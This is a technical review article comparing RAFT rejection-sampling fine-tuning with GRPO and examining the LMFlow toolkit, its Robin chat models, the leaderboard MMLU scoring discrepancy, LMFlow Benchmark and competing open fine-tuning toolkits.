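| GRPO, positive weights only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Reinforce, raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |

The paper gives an average of 13.4 for the Llama model before training, but the five scores in that row average 17.2. With the corrected average, RAFT's gain on Llama is 1.8 points, not 5.6.

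Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable. That fits the 0.5B model, whose reward and answer length collapsed within 20 training steps. The conclusion is too strong for the 1.5B model, where RAFT achieved 3.2 of GRPO's 4.5 points of improvement. This comparison slightly favors RAFT because one of the five benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 problems, of which RAFT solved 10 and GRPO 8. On the other four, GRPO leads by an average of 2.9 points.

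The reward may have contributed to the collapse. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the top-ranked answer to each prompt and mention no minimum score. Without a minimum, if all eight answers were wrong, RAFT would have trained on a well-formatted wrong answer as strongly as on a correct one. A weak model often gets all eight wrong, and a very short answer can satisfy the format.

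The Reinforce result weakly supports this explanation. With raw rewards, Reinforce has no negative weights either, but it gives a wrong answer in the right format only a tenth as much weight as a correct answer without that format. Under that rule, the 0.5B model improved to 22.6. However, Reinforce was unstable in other ways and left the 1.5B model worse than before. The RAFT run also had no KL penalty, while the GRPO run did.

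The damage to the 0.5B model was also uneven. RAFT cut its GSM8K score from 41.5 to 14.1, but its score on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary school problems, rose from 34.3 to 35.2. The model could evidently still do arithmetic, but had probably learned to answer English questions without working through them.

### A test with answers sampled once

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) asked whether GRPO's advantage comes from its training data, and whether rejection sampling could match GRPO if given the same prompts. In each problem, the model takes a range of integers, filters and transforms them step by step, and reports a single number, such as the count or the median. The main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base and 73 prompts that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. GRPO sampled new answers at each of 300 steps. One-round rejection sampling drew 192 answers per prompt from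 the base model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones.

| Training | Accuracy on 300 test problems, % |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3 |
| One round of rejection sampling | 66.9 |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 77.8 |

The design gave rejection sampling a fair chance. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training, and tried nine combinations of settings for one-round training on each of three prompt sets but only one recipe for GRPO. GRPO drew more answers in total (19,200 compared with 14,016), but the extra answers can't explain the result, because GRPO also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets where the totals were equal.

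The table shows accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. With random sampling, one-round training did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. As with LMFlow's medical models, such a gain may come largely from learning the expected format.

GRPO reached between 70.1% and 77.1% by the same measure, mostly by making the model more reliable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model already solved 98% of them at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models did. RAFT ought to work when a model can already produce correct solutions, but three rounds of training closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one round and GRPO. Re-running the same test on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

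### Why the results differ

The tests differ in several ways, and no single difference explains all the results. Chaudhry attributes the contrast with Xiong and colleagues' results partly to how often the model generates new answers. In the 2025 test, RAFT sampled from the current model for every batch, while Chaudhry's versions sampled once or three times and trained for several passes on the same answers. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports a similar failure of one-round training, with a score of 0.225 before training and 0.223 after.

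In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), however, one round of RAFT raised an agent's score on turn-based tasks from 51.5% to between 63.5% and 71.0%, depending on the checkpoint, and a second round brought no further gain. Frequent sampling can also fail, as it did when the 0.5B model in Carrino and colleagues' test collapsed while training on fresh answers.

The mix of easy and hard prompts probably matters as much. About a third of the prompts in one of Chaudhry's sets were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for training. GRPO's gain on that set came mostly from hard problems. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, tested this imbalance directly. RAFT scored 51.2 when it trained on all correct answers and 67.2 when it used at most five per prompt. RAFT++ scored 60.4, so the cap helped more than importance sampling and clipping did. *Zephyrus-R1*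 (2026), a weather-reporting agent, used a cap of two.

Yao and colleagues addressed the imbalance during sampling. Their method, GVM, generally gives more attempts to prompts that the model rarely solves, but limits attempts on those it seems unable to solve. On five mathematics benchmarks, GVM raised RAFT++'s score with a 1.5B Qwen model from 36.4 to 39.6, compared with 38.1 for plain GRPO. GRPO with GVM scored 40.4. With the 7B model, RAFT++ and GRPO both scored 49.1 without GVM, and adding it made little difference.

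These results suggest that training only on successes is riskier for small models, which produce fewer correct answers to learn from. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Chaudhry's 4B model gained much less from rejection sampling than Carrino and colleagues' 1.5B model. The task and the size of the prompt set also differed. Seventy-three counting problems offer far less variety than 860,000 mathematics problems, and training repeatedly on a few correct answers to each makes them easier to memorize.

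The clearest evidence for using failed answers comes from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026). They sampled 20 answers to each of 50 problems from an untrained 1.5B Qwen model, with no resampling, and trained on the tokens where the model had been most uncertain. Using only the correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 29.8% to 39.8%. Adding the wrong answers with negative weights raised it to 50.2%, close to the 49.6% scored by a publicly released GRPO version of the model. The wrong answers therefore accounted for about half the gain, though this was an ablation on a single model.

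Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained coding agents on long runs, where many steps may be sound even if the final patch fails its tests. Ordinary rejection sampling, which they call a standard method for such agents, improved the share of solved tasks by 2.4%. The improvement was 3.7% when they kept the failed runs and had another model mark the faulty steps, so that the agent saw these steps but did not learn to reproduce them.

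## The Robin models and LMFlow's place among open tools

Robin is a series of chat models that Zhang's group made by instruction-tuning LLaMA with LMFlow. The name refers to the bird and to Robin Hood, because the group hoped to bring something like ChatGPT to everyone. According to LMFlow's release news, copied on the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, the group released the first Robin-7B on 21 April 2023. Version 2 came out at 7 billion parameters on 9 May and at 13 and 33 billion on 30 May. All four sizes, including 65 billion, were available by 16 June.

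LMFlow's *Robin Model Card* lists the training data for version 2, 102,000 examples in English and 90,000 in Chinese:

| Source | English | Chinese | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 50,000 | 10,000 | Conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared |
| GPT-4-LLM | 52,000 | – | Instructions with answers by GPT-4 |
| BELLE | – | 80,000 | Machine-generated instructions and answers |

Other language models wrote nearly all the answers, so Robin learned by imitation, as Alpaca had.

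Robin does not appear to have used RAFT. Diao and colleagues call it an instruction-tuned model and test RAFT separately, on a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF instead of Robin's data. The model card mentions no reward model or preference data. In the toolkit's May 2023 instructions, they write that their tuning followed Alpaca and Vicuna, a LLaMA chatbot trained on ShareGPT conversations. Robin's scores are therefore evidence about the toolkit and the data mix, not RAFT.

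### Why the group released only deltas

The group published version 2 as deltas, the differences between Robin's weights and LLaMA's, so it doesn't run on its own. If a weight is 0.120 in LLaMA and 0.127 in Robin, the delta file holds 0.007. A user who has LLaMA runs a short script that adds each delta to the matching LLaMA weight.

The group probably released Robin as a delta, the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use and required each user to apply to Meta for the weights. Publishing the full Robin weights would in effect have given LLaMA to anyone, whereas a delta is useless without the original. Robin's own licence is also non-commercial. For companies, the group released two other models in April, Parakeets-2.7B and Cokatoo-7B, built on GPT-Neo and StableLM instead of LLaMA.

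The precaution soon failed, because a third party merged the deltas with LLaMA and posted complete models, such as *robin 7B v2 fp16* on Hugging Face. The official test scores for Robin-65B later came from one of these copies.

### How much of the leaderboard gain survives

The group's main evidence for Robin came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. In mid-2023 it averaged scores on four tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law and medicine. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

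| Size | LLaMA average | Robin v2 average | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.6 | 51.7 | 4.1 |
| 13B | 51.8 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| 33B | 56.9 | 64.1 | 7.2 |
| 65B | 58.3 | 65.2 | 6.9 |

Diao and colleagues wrote that the two largest models were "firmly securing the top positions". The more careful release news attributes the 33B score to "our offline evaluation", meaning that the group ran the leaderboard's tests itself. That is fine as long as both models in a comparison are evaluated on the same test in the same way.

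The Robin models probably didn't improve on LLaMA as much as the paper reports. About half of the 65B model's gain comes from MMLU, where the paper lists Robin at 62.6 and LLaMA at 48.8, but Meta had published 63.4 for the same LLaMA model. Other users had also noticed the discrepancy, and Hugging Face investigated it in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023).

Every MMLU question has four options. The original evaluation code gives the model the question and options, then compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The leaderboard used a January 2023 version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, so an option's wording and length affected its score. For example, an option with three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 12.5%, while an option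 with ten tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total of only 2.8%. The code would choose the shorter option unless it corrected for length.

| MMLU score | LLaMA, leaderboard's old code | LLaMA, original code | Robin v2, group's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 34.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| 13B | 37.7 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 33B | 45.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| 65B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 62.6 |

The choice of code even changed the ranking. Falcon-40B, a rival open model, beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points under the old code and lost to it by 7.8 under the original. Users in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* also reported a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models. Hugging Face then corrected the results on the leaderboard.

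An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, later copied the corrected scores for LLaMA-65B to the model's page. It did the same for the merged copy of Robin-65B, in *Adding Evaluation Results*.

| 65B models | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, as listed in the LMFlow paper | 57.8 | 84.2 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.3 |
| LLaMA, corrected leaderboard | 63.5 | 86.1 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
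| Robin, as listed in the LMFlow paper | 61.9 | 84.6 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
| Robin, corrected leaderboard | 62.0 | 84.6 | 62.5 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

LLaMA's average rose by 5.9 points, while Robin's hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the group tested Robin with the repaired code but took LLaMA's scores from the uncorrected leaderboard. The fault affected Guanaco-65B, another chat model based on LLaMA, though Robin could in principle have been unaffected. Guanaco's four-test average was 62.2 in the LMFlow paper, and a user in the discussion thread reported 66.8 with the repaired code.

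On the corrected scores, Robin-65B's lead over LLaMA shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.1. All of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA, where Robin scores 8.9 points higher. It is about 1.5 points behind on each of the other three tests. The leaderboard later added three more tests, and across all seven LLaMA leads 54.6 to 53.6. The largest difference is on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, where Robin scores 27.0 and LLaMA 37.2. Some of that gap may be due to how the test was scored. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face explains that its GSM8K test treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalized wordy models.

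The smaller models probably kept more of their gain. Using the original code's MMLU scores for LLaMA reduces the lead to 3.9 points at 7B, 5.0 at 13B and 4.0 at 33B. These figures are still too high if LLaMA's other three scores were also too low, as they were at 65B. Applying the 65B corrections to those scores would remove another 2.2 points, leaving leads of roughly 2 to 3 points.

The TruthfulQA gain also isn't specific to Robin. Among the 13B models in the LMFlow paper, LLaMA scores 39.9, Robin 50.8, Vicuna 49.8, and Baize, which learned from conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, 48.3. Imitating ChatGPT's cautious answers seems to produce most of this improvement, regardless of the toolkit. Hugging Face later found that some developers had included TruthfulQA itself in their instruction data, although nothing indicates that Zhang's group did.

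The same problem may affect one of the medical results. Diao and colleagues report that task tuning raised LLaMA-33B's average on six medical and biological subjects in MMLU from 39.3 to 62.9. They don't specify the evaluation code, but 39.3 is far below the 58.4 that the model scores over all subjects under the original code. Much of the 23.6-point gain could come from how the untuned model was scored.

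A four-option exam doesn't measure how well a model follows requests or holds a conversation, so none of this shows that Robin is a bad chatbot. A small loss of exam accuracy would be a reasonable tradeoff for a model that people could talk to.

### LMFlow Benchmark

LMFlow (2023) introduced LMFlow Benchmark, a separate test for conversation, in the same week as Robin-7B-v2, as a cheap alternative to human judges or GPT-4. The test shows the model the conversation preceding an existing answer and measures how well the model predicts that answer. The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same sum of −log p that SFT minimizes, and lower is better. An answer of 100 tokens, each predicted with probability 0.5, has an NLL of about 69. The developers preferred NLL to perplexity because perplexity is an average per token, which gives an unfair advantage to models that split text into more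 tokens.

The test data were 183 English conversations between people and ChatGPT, 767 instructions with answers by GPT-4, and seven multiple-choice sets on common sense.

| Model | Chat, NLL | Instructions, NLL | Common sense, NLL | Common sense, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 173.5 | 214 | 113.7 | 63.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 165 | 211 | 141.6 | 61.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 160 | 206 | 140.0 | 63.3 |
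| Robin-7B | 155 | 180 | 130.1 | 62.9 |

The original table gives LLaMA-7B an average accuracy of 62.7, but its seven scores average 63.4.

The developers concluded from these results that Robin-7B performs on a par with Vicuna-13B, a model almost twice its size. The chat and instruction scores only weakly support this, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and much of Robin's training data, so a model can score well simply by having learned their phrasing. Robin leads Vicuna-13B by 5 points on chat, where both had trained on ShareGPT conversations, and by 26 points on the GPT-4 instructions. The developers drew those instructions from the project that supplied 52,000 of Robin's training examples, and they don't mention keeping the test questions out of the training set, so some of that lead could be memorization.

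Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how well a model predicts reference answers, is a less reliable guide to accuracy when models differ in both size and tuning. On the common-sense questions, NLL and accuracy rank six untuned models identically, which is good evidence for the method. They also agree on the order of LLaMA-7B and its two tuned versions. But Vicuna-13B, which is as accurate as LLaMA-7B, predicts the reference answers far worse, with an NLL of 140.0 compared with 113.7. Chat tuning changes how a model phrases an answer, so a terse reference becomes less likely even if the model can pick the right option. Robin-7B and Vicuna-13B also differ in both size and tuning, so NLL is a less reliable way to compare them.

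LMFlow Benchmark is more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model during training, which its developers also intended. Using it, they found that chat tuning had reduced the common-sense ability of both Vicuna and Robin. They suggested that Robin lost less because it trained for two passes over about 600 MB of text, while Vicuna trained for three passes over about 900 MB. That is plausible, but the two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

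The developers added a few sample conversations. In one, a user asks for more detail on the fifth item in a list of foods. Vicuna-13B describes barbecue, the fourth item in its list. Robin-7B correctly picks international cuisine but recommends only Mexican restaurants. The developers chose these examples themselves and reported no blind human comparison of Robin with other chatbots.

Probably few people use Robin today. Hugging Face's *OptimalScale* page shows that the group last updated the four deltas in July 2023. In 2026 each had about 1,700 downloads a month. The near-identical counts for the 7B and 65B models suggest automated downloads, since real users would mostly choose the smaller one. Hugging Face has also archived the leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

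### Was LMFlow the first complete pipeline?

In the revised LMFlow paper, Diao and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, LMFlow was the first toolkit to cover the whole process of adapting a model. They compared it with Transformers, Accelerate, DeepSpeed and TRL across nine features, and only LMFlow had all nine.

The claim doesn't hold for the core sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. ColossalChat offered all three stages for LLaMA in late March 2023, about two weeks before LMFlow announced RAFT on 10 April. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat within days of RAFT, with scripts for the same three stages and a way to chat with the resulting model. The paper's comparison includes DeepSpeed but marks it as lacking RLHF, and omits DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat. It also lists only RLHF for TRL, although TRL had tools for SFT and reward modelling by June 2023.

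The case for LMFlow is stronger on breadth. Its nine features include continued pretraining, adding new words to a model's vocabulary, handling longer texts, and training on images. Few toolkits of the time combined all of these with RLHF, though LMFlow added them gradually, with image support in July 2023 and support for longer texts in August. LMFlow can fairly be described as one of the first toolkits to cover so many stages with one set of scripts.

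### Adoption and maintenance

LMFlow had more than 2,400 stars on GitHub a week after its release, according to *One Week Anniversary of LMFlow Release* by the developer shizhediao. People star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Ecosyste.ms counted 8,170 stars in August 2024, and SourcePulse's *LMFlow by OptimalScale* page showed 8,453 a year later. The total was about 8,500 in December 2025. More than a quarter of the stars came in the first week, and fewer than 300 came in the year to August 2025. Stars measure interest better than use, but the slowdown suggests that most new users were choosing other tools by then.

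Diao and colleagues name two other projects that used LMFlow, AstroLLaMA-Chat for astronomy and MarineGPT for questions about the ocean. Both show that the toolkit worked beyond medicine, but neither is independent evidence of adoption, because LMFlow developers co-wrote both papers. LMFlow's best demo award at NAACL 2024 is a stronger sign of outside recognition, since the conference judged the software alongside other groups' systems.

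The group kept adding to LMFlow in 2024, with LISA and conversation templates for Llama 3 in spring, a choice of optimizers in June, and support for Nvidia's Hymba models in December. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2025, streamlined the code and added full support for Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running the same training script on one or many GPUs. The previous version, 0.0.10, remains available and is the safer choice for anyone repeating the 2023 experiments.

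LMFlow can still fine-tune models on modest hardware. Its developers estimate that a 7B model needs 16 GB of memory with LoRA, or 6 GB with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at four bits each. They estimate 120 GB for full training, about double the 59 GB measured in the group's LISA experiments. Memory use depends on numerical precision, text length and batch size, so the larger figure is safer for planning.

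### The alternatives in 2026

The main open toolkits now overlap a good deal, but they began with different purposes:

| Toolkit | Origin | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| LMFlow | HKUST | Continued pretraining, SFT, LISA and RAFT through ready-made scripts |
| TRL | Hugging Face | Separate trainers for SFT, reward models, DPO and GRPO |
| LLaMA-Factory | Independent developers | Fine-tuning many kinds of model from a settings file or web page |
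| SWIFT | ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site | SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning for text and multimodal models |
| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | Reinforcement learning spread over many GPUs |
| verl | ByteDance | Large-scale reinforcement learning with interchangeable training and generation software |

LLaMA-Factory and SWIFT are the closest to LMFlow's original aim. Both let users fine-tune a new model with little or no programming, and they support a much wider range of models than LMFlow does. TRL suits people who write their own training code, and its trainers work directly with the Hugging Face libraries that LMFlow also depends on. For a small group that only wants to run SFT or LoRA on a recent model, all three are probably easier starting points than LMFlow because more people use them and report problems.

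The gap is wider for reinforcement learning. GRPO doesn't appear in LMFlow's release news up to July 2025, while TRL, SWIFT, OpenRLHF and verl all offer it. Generating answers takes up much of the running time of these methods, so OpenRLHF and verl use vLLM, a fast text-generation program, and update its weights after each training step. LMFlow can also generate text with vLLM, but RAFT runs generation, scoring and training as separate jobs. This suits a few large rounds but is slow when a method needs new answers for every small batch over hundreds of steps.

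RAFT's developers used verl for their 2025 comparison of RAFT with PPO and GRPO, which needed newly generated answers for every batch. Running every method in one framework also made differences in speed or implementation less likely to distort the results. That risk was a weakness of the 2023 comparison between RAFT and PPO. RAFT needs little beyond sampling, scoring and SFT, so it can be moved to another toolkit with modest effort and has never depended on LMFlow's popularity.
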